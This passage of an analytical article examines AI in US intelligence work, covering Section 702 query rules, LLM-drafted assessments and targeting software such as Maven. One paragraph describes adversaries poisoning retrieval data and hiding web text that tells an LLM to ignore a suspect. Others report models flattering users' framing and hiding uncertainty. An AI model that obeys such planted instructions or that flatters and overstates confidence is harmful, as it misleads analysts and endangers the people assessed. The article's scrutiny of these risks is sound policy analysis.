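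The CIA's procedures, unlike the NSA's, had no separate category for processing. The court approved the system anyway, because it retrieves nothing until an analyst makes a proper query. According to ODNI, the only changes the government proposed to the procedures that year were additions to the FBI's querying rules. The CIA therefore introduced a new kind of automated reading under rules it had written in 2019.

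What these systems do is classified. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that they resemble a search engine with an LLM inside, which indexes documents by meaning and then responds when someone enters a question. The few unredacted facts about the CIA tool fit that description, but they would also fit simpler software. The NSA submitted its new definitions in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out, so its lawyers may well have had older technology in mind. The definitions would still cover an LLM, because they depend on what a machine does with its output and set no limit on how much it may understand.

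### Does it matter if nobody reads it?

The court also had to apply the US constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Judges decide whether a search is reasonable by weighing its intrusion on privacy against the government's need for it. The court considered machine processing much less intrusive than a person reading the messages, and thought it might even protect privacy. It weighed that intrusion against the government's strong interest in foreign intelligence. The court did not explain why reading by a machine intrudes less, or decide how the amendment applies to a query that a machine makes by itself.

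*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* tries to supply the missing reason. It builds on the work of Orin Kerr, a law professor who argues that the Supreme Court ties intrusions on privacy to the moment when a person observes something. A strict version of this view, in which a machine can do no harm unless it reveals information to somebody, fails in the air-travel case, where the traveller is harmed although nobody has read anything. The note therefore widens the test to treat information as observable once it leaves an automated system, whether as text on a screen or as a name on a list. Until then, the note argues, the information harms no one, so the law should scrutinise whatever moves it out of the system. Kerr leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because the technology is a black box, but the note responds that its inner workings matter less when the test is observability.

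This account explains the court's decision neatly, and it seems right that the worst harms happen at the boundary, but it works less well when the machine's output includes conclusions. An old-fashioned index records that the cousin's email contains the word "fertiliser". An LLM might store the sentence "appears to handle payments for the smugglers". Neither record has any effect until an analyst searches, and the query rules require her to justify her search term either way. But the index leads her to an email she must interpret herself, while the LLM gives her an interpretation, possibly a wrong one, about an American whom nobody suspected. The query rules don't test that interpretation.

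The note also predicts that the query rules will keep AI out of the final stage of surveillance, where information reaches the people who use it, because each query needs a factual justification beforehand and current systems probably can't give one without first looking at the protected data. That prediction looks weak, because an AI agent that receives a tip from outside the database could draft a justification before it searches, as an analyst does. The note allows for this exception, but AI agents make it more important. If an agent drafts 300 justifications a day for one officer to sign, the agency will have all the required records, but the officer's approval will be a formality.

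### Rules that assume slow readers

Faiza Patel, writing in Just Security, thinks LLMs weaken the rules even where agencies follow them. An agency can keep Americans' information beyond the five-year limit if a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence requirement. When people had to find the reasons, they could do this for only a small part of the collection. A model can produce reasons for enormous quantities, so she argues that the official's signature, though still required, becomes a weaker check. Analysts may also start marking material as potentially useful because a model might one day find a connection in it.

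She also doubts that masking will keep identities hidden. An analyst who wants to know who "USP1" is must ask the agency that wrote the report, which considers whether he needs the name and logs its decision. A model with access to several reports might infer the name from the surrounding details, as LLMs have done with anonymised interviews. There would be no request to log, but the guess could still influence which databases somebody searches next.

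Her third concern is searching by meaning. The court's reasoning partly answers it, because an analyst who asks in plain language who is helping the clerk avoid customs is still making a query, and still needs a purpose and a justification. But the extra protections for Americans apply only when the search term identifies an American, and the analyst never types the cousin's name, so no NSA lawyer has to approve the question in advance, even if the cousin's email is the first result. A count of searches for Americans would presumably omit the question too.

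Patel argues mostly from what the models make possible. She gives no example of an agency using an LLM to unmask an American in a Section 702 report, though secrecy would make one hard to find. Her prediction about retention is perhaps the most convincing because the model would only have to produce a large number of plausible paragraphs.

All of this applies even more strongly outside Section 702. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs most American spying abroad, allows agencies to collect in bulk without naming a target, and no court supervises them. Under one programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The FBI has no specific rules for searching this material for Americans. Under Section 702, a judge did at least examine the distinction between processing and querying, although it may give the cousin's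 emails little protection.

### Whether each search needs its own justification in court

The surveillance court's line matters only if the query rules protect people once somebody crosses it, and federal courts disagree about whether they do. Four appeals courts have upheld incidental collection, mostly treating the government's interest in foreign intelligence as decisive. One compared the cousin to someone police overhear on a lawful wiretap.

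Searching the collection afterwards is more contentious. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in 2019 that each search for an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must be reasonable on its own. It suggested that such searches might need a warrant, but did not decide the question. The judges noted that police who lawfully seize a phone usually still need a warrant to look through it. They were also struck by the size of the collection, which the oversight board had put at nearly 250 million emails a year by 2011. They wrote that the programme "begins to look more like a dragnet" if the government stores that much and lets domestic investigators search it on request.

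The Second Circuit sent the case back to the district court, which ruled on 10 February 2025 that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching the collected messages. That opinion is heavily redacted and does not bind other courts. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* calls the opinion's analysis probably flawed and says it departs from the Second Circuit's approach.

The surveillance court disagreed with the Second Circuit in 2022 and again in 2024. It judges the programme as a whole and considers the searches reasonable without examining each one, because agencies may target only foreigners abroad, must delete or mask irrelevant information about Americans, and need a foreign intelligence purpose for every search. The Texas note agrees, arguing that a phone can contain a person's whole life, whereas a search of Section 702 data will bring up only what an American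 said in contact with a foreign target.

This is a fair answer to the comparison with phones, at least for one search of one database. It is weaker if software combines the result with location records and purchases, as the tools in the previous section can. The surveillance court's approach also depends on the agencies following their rules, since those rules replace a judge's review of each search.

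### The sealed ruling on filter tools

On 17 March 2026 the court issued a ruling that remains secret. The public knows about its contents only from reporting by the New York Times and the Washington Post, which has been summarised by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that favours a warrant requirement. According to that summary, the Justice Department had shut down a filtering tool that the FBI used in 2024, because agents were running searches with it that didn't follow the 2024 law. The court reportedly found that the FBI then used a similar tool to do the same thing, this time apparently with the department's approval. The NSA and CIA were reportedly using such tools too.

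A filter narrows a list that is already open, and any spreadsheet can do this without AI. Suppose an FBI agent opens all the clerk's email for a good reason, then filters it by the cousin's address. He sees the same messages he would have found by searching for her address. If the system treats this as only narrowing a list, he needs no approval and leaves no record of having looked for an American.

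Under the reasoning of the 2023 ruling, such a filter would count as a query, because it uses a term to bring up messages for a person to read. The court's published reasoning therefore seems adequate for this case. If the reporting is right, the agencies themselves misclassified the tool, and outsiders could not have corrected the error because nobody had disclosed the classification.

The government's published figures look much better. According to ODNI, the surveillance court put the FBI's rate of noncompliance with the query standard at about 1.8 per cent in its 2023 opinion. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the privacy community anoni.net, quotes the government's description of the 2025 figure as "slightly increased", though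 it was 34 per cent above the low 2024 figure.

The fall since 2022 may well reflect better training and stricter approvals. But some searches may have moved into tools whose searches the FBI did not count as queries, and nobody can separate the two explanations using the public figures. The Brennan Center argues that the improvement can't be taken at face value because no one audited the searches made with the filter tool. That seems right, since a low error rate among recorded searches is reassuring only if the record includes all of them.

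Publishing the ruling might settle some of this. Opinions from the court that contain significant legal interpretations must become public within 180 days, as The American Prospect (2026) reported in May. The deadline for the 17 March ruling was 13 September, but the government had still not published it in early December.

### A lapsed law and an unfinished bill

For much of the spring, Congress debated renewing Section 702 without a public version of the ruling. The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. In 2024, an amendment to require a warrant before searches for Americans had failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). In 2026, House leaders blocked another vote on a warrant, but Republican rebels helped to defeat a five-year extension and an 18-month one, and Congress extended the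 law by ten days.

The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with limited changes. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), a National Public Radio report, says the bill would have required federal law enforcement to get a lawyer's approval for targeted reviews of Americans' information and to give ODNI a written justification for each query. Misuse could have led to up to five years in prison. But the Speaker had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the Senate instead sent back a 45-day extension, which the House passed 261 to 111.

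The extension ran out on 12 June and Congress did not replace it. Just Security attributes the lapse partly to some lawmakers' concerns about a nomination to an intelligence post. Collection has continued because the law allows it until the court's current certification expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will happen on 17 March 2027. Until then, American companies must keep handing over the data.

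In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, before the new Congress took office. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) objects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. More than 25 civil society groups also opposed using the defence bill and asked for a warrant or other court order before searches for Americans' private communications. The latest position given in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* is from 18 November, when negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702 and it was unclear whether any renewal would come with a warrant requirement.

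Opponents of a warrant say it would slow urgent work. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that the government should not need separate permission to look at information it had already collected lawfully. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702 information. That is a strong argument for the collection, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the value comes from searching for Americans. The FBI counted 7,413 such searches in a year when the programme had nearly 350,000 foreign targets, so a warrant requirement would leave most of the programme unchanged.

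A warrant rule for searches that name an American might also leave most machine reading alone. It would stop an agent from typing in the cousin's name without a judge's approval, but it would not clearly cover the software that scored her email on arrival, or the analyst who found it by asking about customs fraud. The House bill's changes concerned searches and their misuse, and the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* lists similar worries from the previous renewal, including searches without warrants and missing data on incidental collection. Patel wants Congress to go further by making agencies show that their limits on retention, masking and querying still work when a model is reading. A warrant rule would not help the clerk, because the proposals protect only Americans.

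## Who makes the judgement when AI drafts an intelligence assessment?

Query rules require an analyst to have a proper reason to search, but they have little effect on how she interprets the results. Analysts have always done that interpretation, but an LLM can now draft the whole assessment, and the CIA has already used AI to generate an intelligence report. An analyst who signs an AI draft still makes the judgement if she can find out what the software left out and has time to change its conclusion. Otherwise, most of the judgement has been made before she reads the draft.

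### From a question to a draft

An LLM's training data usually contains no secret reports and nothing from the past few weeks, so other software has to find relevant documents and add them to the model's input. In the port story, the AI agent might rank 40,000 documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, then keep the top 50. An analyst would have chosen the search herself, and might have changed it after reading something odd. If the ship's manifest ranks 51st, the model writes the draft without it, and nothing in the draft shows that it was left out.

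The software then picks passages from those 50 documents and can lose context. An informant's report might say in its second paragraph that the clerk met a smuggler, and in its ninth that the informant owes the clerk money. If the software keeps only the second paragraph, the meeting looks like an ordinary fact, with no sign that the informant may hold a grudge.

Small losses of this kind can reverse a conclusion. The supervisor in the port story asked whether two reports about the clerk came from the same informant. Suppose an analyst starts with a one in five chance that the port handles smuggled arms, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks an informant is three times as likely to report smuggling if it is really happening. Each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

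$$\frac{1}{4}\times 3=\frac{3}{4}\qquad\qquad \frac{1}{4}\times 3\times 3=\frac{9}{4}$$

If both reports came from one informant repeating himself, they should count roughly as one, which gives odds of about 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. Counting them as two independent reports gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. On the official US scale, 43 per cent is "unlikely" and 69 per cent is "likely". A draft that misses the repetition will describe the smuggling as likely when the evidence makes it unlikely, even if every sentence about the reports is accurate.

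The LLM then writes the draft by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. The retrieved passages make accurate wording more likely but don't guarantee it. The model may cite a report that doesn't exist, which a reviewer can catch quickly. It may also cite a real report for something the report doesn't contain, which she can catch only by opening it. If each cited claim had a 95 per cent chance of being right, and errors were independent, a draft with 20 such claims would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Checking those claims at three minutes each would take an hour, so the analyst with twelve drafts to clear in a morning would need twelve hours.

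The key judgement can also depend on how the analyst phrased her question. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model asked for evidence that the clerk smuggles arms will probably find some, but if she had asked about fertiliser, it might have argued for that just as fluently. An eager junior colleague can pose a similar problem, but may at least say that he found nothing. *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), a conference account by NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, reports that Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI said models are reluctant to reveal that they don't know an answer because they aim to be helpful.

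Finally, the model attaches a likelihood and a confidence level. It generates the word "likely" the same way it generates every other word, so the word may not reflect any estimate of the odds. The agency can ask the model for a number instead, but LLMs tend to be overconfident. To correct for this, the agency would need many of the model's past estimates on questions whose answers are now known.

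Intelligence agencies risk all the errors that an ordinary business does when it uses an LLM to summarise documents, and they also have opponents who plant documents for them to find. A foreign service could publish twenty articles about a fictitious arms dealer at the port, and a retrieval system might treat them as twenty sources. It could also hide text in a web page that instructs any LLM reading it to ignore the clerk. According to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, speakers at a Washington summit raised this risk and worried that people would trust a confident answer built on poisoned data. They recommended using small language models trained on carefully vetted material to detect manipulation. Vetted material is safer but less likely to include the first report of something new.

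### What the CIA has disclosed about its first AI report

Deputy Director Ellis mentioned the report on 9 April 2026 at the same summit, organised by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes American technology in national security. Published accounts describe AI's role in it differently. SCSP calls the report "AI-assisted". Defense One, which had a reporter in the room, wrote that the agency had used AI to generate it. Politico called it "autonomous", according to a copy of its article on the blog Simple News Channel (2026), and The Decoder, relaying Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said the AI had written it "without human involvement".

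None of these accounts quotes Ellis on how the agency made the report, so "without human involvement" is Semafor's description and may not be his. They also leave out who set the question, who chose the sources, whether an officer reviewed the text before it went out, and whether any policymaker received it. The software might have done everything from choosing the topic to sending out the report, or an officer might have given it a set of documents, read the result and approved it.

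The report may not have been an assessment. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), by a technologist who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies. The directorate's reports mainly pass on what sources have said. If the technologist is right, the AI may have written up raw intelligence, which takes much less judgement than deciding what the intelligence means. No other account mentions the directorate, so this is weak evidence.

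Ellis was clearer about the AI "co-workers" he has promised analysts, a classified form of generative AI due on every analytic platform at the agency within about two years. They are meant to draft key judgements, test conclusions, edit for clarity, spot trends and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. Similar software would therefore both write a judgement and check it. A model that misread the clerk's message while drafting may misread it again while checking, just as two programs that flag suspects can share a mistake.

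He also said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. These include translation and processing large datasets, but the accounts don't say how many write analysis. Simple News Channel's copy of the Politico article says the agency "tested" 300 projects, so some may never have gone into regular use.

The agencies' attitude to AI has changed quickly. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) found that managers of analysts were banning generative AI or restricting it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. Fortune (2024) reported that officials were acutely aware that the technology was "young and brittle". By June 2026 the president had directed agencies in a memorandum to buy AI faster, and in September Ellis said the CIA was already giving its officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*.

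### Osiris, ChatDIA and machine-made imagery reports

The CIA's best-known LLM tool, Osiris, works on open-source intelligence, which is material that anyone can obtain or buy. According to The Cipher Brief, Osiris summarises large volumes of this material and answers analysts' follow-up questions through a chatbot. Open sources are a sensible place to start using LLMs because an analyst who doubts a summary can often check the original news article.

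ChatDIA is harder to assess because SCSP's account doesn't explain what it does or how often it is wrong. Its name suggests a chatbot from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the armed forces. SCSP reports that the US military's Indo-Pacific Command pairs technical experts with its commands to deploy tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months, and then updates the code as commanders' needs change.

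Imagery analysts may have gone furthest in handing over whole products to AI. The Cipher Brief's contributor writes, in a passage about imagery, that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement", but gives no example or source. If the claim is true, how much it matters depends on what the products contain. Someone can check a count of eleven aircraft at an airbase against the image, but no image can settle whether the aircraft are there to prepare an attack.

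In November 2026 news outlets reported that attackers had broken into an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts used for open-source research. According to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About 11 Days*, experts worried mainly that the analysts' searches would reveal what the United States was interested in. The article doesn't identify the system as Osiris or report that the attackers altered anything. But an attacker who can also add documents to such a system could plant false reports in the collection an LLM draws on, and knowing the analysts' searches would help the attacker choose which reports to plant.

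### Can a draft meet the analytic standards?

US agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the September 2001 attacks and their own mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the official scale of likelihood, contains nine standards of analytic tradecraft, meaning how analysts reach and present judgements. It separately requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. An LLM can meet some of these requirements better than others.

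| Requirement | What an LLM can do | How a reviewer could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the quality of sources | Repeat any reliability notes it receives | Open the cited passages and the notes on each source |
| Explain uncertainty | Use the permitted phrases correctly | Compare earlier "likely" judgements with what happened |
| Separate evidence from assumption | Label each sentence, sometimes wrongly | Trace every labelled fact to a document |
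| Consider alternatives | List several in seconds | Search for evidence that would favour each one |
| Explain changes from earlier judgements | Compare the draft with old reports | Read the reports side by side |
| Stay independent of politics | Follow whatever instructions it has | Inspect the instructions and rerun the draft with different ones |

The middle column is mostly about form, which LLMs are very good at. This removes a clue that reviewers have relied on. When an analyst left out alternatives, his supervisor could suspect that he hadn't thought of any. An LLM's draft will include a tidy paragraph of alternatives whether or not any evidence supports them. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that tradecraft was already at risk of becoming a "performative" exercise. Software that can instantly produce the expected form is likely to make this worse.

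Checking citations also fails to show what the draft left out. A reviewer can confirm all 20 claims about the port without learning that the manifest came 51st. Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst who now works for an AI supplier, makes a similar point in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. When an analyst pastes part of a report into an AI system, he says, she knows what she left out but her reviewer does not. He wants each product to carry a record of its sources, its open questions, and which of the AI's proposals the analyst accepted or rejected.

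Suitor's company would presumably like to sell such a system, but the proposal is good, and The Cipher Brief's practitioners want something similar. A log would show the reviewer that the manifest was in the collection and that the software passed over it. She would still have to find it in the log, though, which might list thousands of rejected documents for one draft. She could read a random sample of them. She could also test the system by adding ten documents she knows are important and counting how many the draft uses. If it uses six, she has a rough measure of how much the system omits, which she could not get by checking citations, however many she checked.

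She can't rely on the model's explanation of how it reached its conclusion, because that explanation may not be the real reason. Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at Notre Dame, told the Virginia conference that AI's ability to explain its reasoning is crucial to confidence in it, but that no AI in the public or private sector can do this yet.

The CIA plans to have the software on every analyst's screen within two years, but it hasn't published its own answers. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis has said that analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. Its contributor says Ellis's questions include how much confidence to place in a machine's insight and how to tell AI's synthesis from human judgement.

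Banning LLM drafts would avoid the problem inside the agency but might not help policymakers. Hersman said that leaders frustrated by secretive sources and methods may turn to their own LLMs for advice, and that many of these leaders don't understand or care about tradecraft. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete if they don't change. A minister who asks a commercial chatbot gets an answer that has no source notes or scale of likelihood and that nobody has reviewed. An AI draft that an analyst has checked, even briefly, is probably better than that.

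### Political pressure on a machine

An analyst can resist a minister who wants a particular answer, and she can complain to an ombuds office if her superiors pressure her. An LLM follows its instructions, and most systems have standing instructions that users never see. A sentence added to them could make every draft at the agency a little softer on one country or harder on another. To get the same result from people, a director would have to persuade hundreds of analysts, some of whom would disclose the request.

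No published account suggests that anyone at the CIA has done this. But the concern is practical, because President Trump and CIA Director John Ratcliffe have both promised to root out what they describe as a left-wing tilt in the agencies, according to Simple News Channel's copy of the Politico article. Someone will have to decide what a neutral draft looks like, and the company that trained the model will already have made some of those decisions.

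Software can also make pressure on an assessment easier to detect. An agency can store every version of a system's instructions and let an inspector general read them, whereas a hint dropped to an analyst in a corridor leaves no record. An inspector could also run the same evidence through last year's instructions and this year's, then compare the two assessments. Nobody can repeat an analyst's work with the pressure removed. This could make machine drafting more independent, but only if agencies keep the old versions and give inspectors access to them.

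Combining analysis with action also threatens independence. Grunspan and colleagues propose turning the intelligence cycle into a continuous process in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. In its last phase, AI would also look for ways to influence adversaries. Russo (2026) objects in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* that this blurs the line between analysing a situation and arguing for a policy. The objection seems right. If the same system runs a campaign to undermine a foreign minister and assesses whether he is losing support, it is partly assessing its own success.

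### Can a model see a surprise coming?

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) argues that AI won't rid governments of strategic surprise, such as an attack they failed to foresee. Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. He accepts that AI summarises well and assesses situations almost instantly, but he doubts its ability to predict events.

Part of Brenner's argument is that agencies struggle to collect information on countries such as North Korea, and that adversaries fill some of the gaps with lies. The data a model does have comes from the past. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system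 trained on history would tend to make the same mistake.

He also argues that better data would not be enough, because the future isn't settled. Weather forecasts are less accurate for dates further ahead, and politics is even harder to predict because governments react to predictions. If Israel mobilises because it expects an attack, Egypt may call the attack off, and the forecast will look wrong. He cites the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack seems, the less its victim expects it and the less risky it becomes.

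The usual reply is that models only have to do better than people. The historical failures Brenner cites were all human. In 1941, American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. An LLM will play out any scenario repeatedly, with no career at stake. An agency can also shuffle the evidence and ask the model the same question fifty times to see whether the order affects the answer. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the previous attempt. At the Virginia conference, Wayne McCool, a former CIA executive, said AI would help analysts set confidence levels if experts integrated it properly.

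Forecasting tests can settle some of this disagreement. Researchers put questions with clear answers to people and models, wait for the answers, and often use the Brier score to mark the results:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences between *p* and *o*, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

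A good average score is weak evidence that a model can warn of surprises, however. Suppose one of 100 countries is attacked this year. One model gives every country a 2 per cent chance of attack and scores 0.0100. Another gives five countries, including the one that is attacked, a 20 per cent chance and the other 95 a 1 per cent chance. It scores 0.0081. Only the second model provides a useful warning, but the scores differ by just 0.0019. If the test also includes 900 everyday questions on which the two models do equally well, the gap shrinks to about 0.0002.

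Even if an LLM outscored the best human forecasters on such a test, Brenner could still be right about surprise. The test would be good evidence about routine questions, such as whether a foreign budget will pass, which analysts answer far more often. Brenner cites no forecasting scores for his position, and the conference account gives none for McCool's. An agency could get better evidence by giving a model only the documents that analysts had before a past surprise and checking whether it warned of it. The model's training would have to have ended before the event, because otherwise its training data might include the outcome. The agency would also need to test the model on many years without a surprise to measure how often it gives false alarms.

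Brenner's other examples concern people who had the evidence and dismissed it. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample signs that it intended to. A model might well have rated the attack as fairly probable, but a better forecast helps only if somebody with authority is willing to believe it, and he could have dismissed the model's warning as he had the others.

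### Learning the job without writing the drafts

Every check described so far needs a reviewer who could have written the assessment herself. Analysts have traditionally learned to do that by writing bad drafts and having a senior colleague criticise them in detail. The CIA journal's June 2026 article on generative AI argues that machine drafting reduces this exchange, so junior analysts get less practice at understanding a problem and forming a judgement. It also argues that LLMs push analysts towards the most common interpretation, when the standards call for dissent and alternatives. Its proposed remedies include using several different models, marking which parts of a product came from AI, and keeping the prompts.

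SCSP expects the opposite effect on training, because software that does the routine sifting should give officers more time for critical thinking and mentoring. That is possible only if managers set the time aside. In September Ellis told a conference that he wanted the CIA's workforce in five years to be "elite" and "minimal", according to MeriTalk. A smaller agency may prefer its senior analysts to clear more drafts instead of mentoring. Routine sifting is also part of the training, because the linguist could recognise the clerk's message as odd only after reading a few hundred ordinary ones.

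Neither the journal article nor SCSP offers measurements of analysts, and any loss of skill would be slow to appear. Today's senior reviewers learned their trade before LLMs could draft assessments, so they can catch mistakes that their successors might miss. An agency could detect a loss of skill early by having trainees write their own assessments before reading the AI's, then comparing both with what happened. This would take up some of the time the software is meant to save.

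## How does machine analysis become a decision to detain or strike?

Before an assessment that a boat is probably carrying weapons leads to an arrest, somebody has to identify particular people or places, decide how sure to be about each one, and get an officer with authority to agree. Software now does a growing share of this work, though a person usually still approves the result. But whoever set the minimum score for sending a name for approval has already made much of the decision, often without seeing any of the names.

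### From a camera to an arrest

Suppose a camera at the port films a white van loading at two in the morning. Detection software draws a box around the van and labels it. A second program reads the number plate and matches it to the clerk, who owns the van but often lends it to his brother. A third combines this with his calls and texts and raises his score from 64 to 72 out of 100. The police have set the threshold at 70, so his name goes on the morning's list of people to detain, a step called nomination. A lawyer checks that the file contains the grounds the law requires, a senior officer approves the list, and a patrol arrests the clerk at breakfast.

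The clerk's brother was driving the van. The lawyer could have learned this from the video, but her file has only a line placing the clerk at the port. She asks whether his presence there, with the other evidence, is enough to detain him. That is a sensible question, but nobody asks who was in the van after the matching step is done.

Armies follow a similar path, though the target is often a building or vehicle rather than a person. In US Army exercises, soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. The military calls this sequence the kill chain.

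### Choosing the threshold

With a threshold of 75, the clerk would have finished his breakfast. The choice of 70 reflects a view about which mistakes are worse. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a smuggler, *W* the harm of detaining someone innocent, and *M* the harm of leaving a smuggler free. Detaining the person does less expected harm when

$$(1-p)W < pM, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

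If the police think a wrongful arrest is as bad as a missed smuggler, they should detain anyone whose probability of smuggling is above 50 per cent. A threshold of 70 per cent makes sense if a wrongful arrest is about 2.3 times as bad, and 90 per cent if it is nine times as bad. The official who sets the threshold may never have compared the two harms. For an air strike, *W* also has to include harm to people nearby.

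This works only if a score of 70 means a 70 per cent chance, which an agency can establish only by checking earlier cases. The figures below are invented for a case in which the scores are accurate in this sense and analysts have 50 hours a day to check the list.

| Threshold | Names on the list | Correct | Wrong | Time to check each name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 30 minutes |
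| 80 | 300 | 265 | 35 | 10 minutes |
| 70 | 700 | 565 | 135 | About 4 minutes |
| 60 | 1,500 | 1,085 | 415 | 2 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 produces seven times as many names and 27 times as many mistakes. Unless the agency adds staff, analysts then have about a seventh of the time to check each name, so the person who sets the threshold also determines how careful those checks can be.

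### "Please terminate all"

A threshold can be as crude as whether a name appears in a database. In spring 2025, US immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that includes people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged. About 6,400 names matched. One was Akshar Patel, a student in Texas whom police had stopped for reckless driving in 2018. The database also recorded that prosecutors had dropped the charge.

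Patel's name went onto a spreadsheet with 734 students. A Homeland Security official who received it replied within 24 hours, "Please terminate all in SEVIS", the system that records foreign students' legal status. Judge Ana Reyes, who heard Patel's case, said the speed suggested that nobody had reviewed the records individually. The government had restored his status by then.

This was ordinary name matching, which needs no AI. But Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would also use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, and would revoke visas. A criminal-records check at least produces a record that a judge can read. Labelling a post as support for Hamas also requires interpreting what the student meant, and a reviewer who sees only the model's label has no basis for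 disagreeing with it.

### Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System brings most of the steps from detection to strike into one program. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew after staff protests, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works.

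Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepts and documents on a single map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. When a user selects one, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The transfers were tedious, but each one gave somebody another chance to look at the target.

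In the best-known claim about Maven, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a cell of about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, but they left out operational details, so outsiders can't tell how performance was measured or how often the cell chose the wrong target. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which is a poor test of whether the cell can identify civilian buildings.

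Others have since made stronger claims. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, said the smaller team could "match and even exceed" the old one, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, whereas Probasco compares numbers of staff.

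She also reports that army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

That leaves little time to correct a detection, and Maven has made errors. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. CSIS says that Maven's performance has since improved dramatically, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

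In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier figure. By 11 March the total number of targets struck had reached 5,500. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that day that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. He also said that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds.

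A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, shows how quickly the military could strike. It is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each target, because many people were working at once and planners may have chosen some of the targets years earlier.

Accounts also differ on what LLMs did. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Maven has used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters for the legal check because a lawyer who receives a target with a finished argument for striking it has to think of the arguments against it herself.

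### The school in Minab

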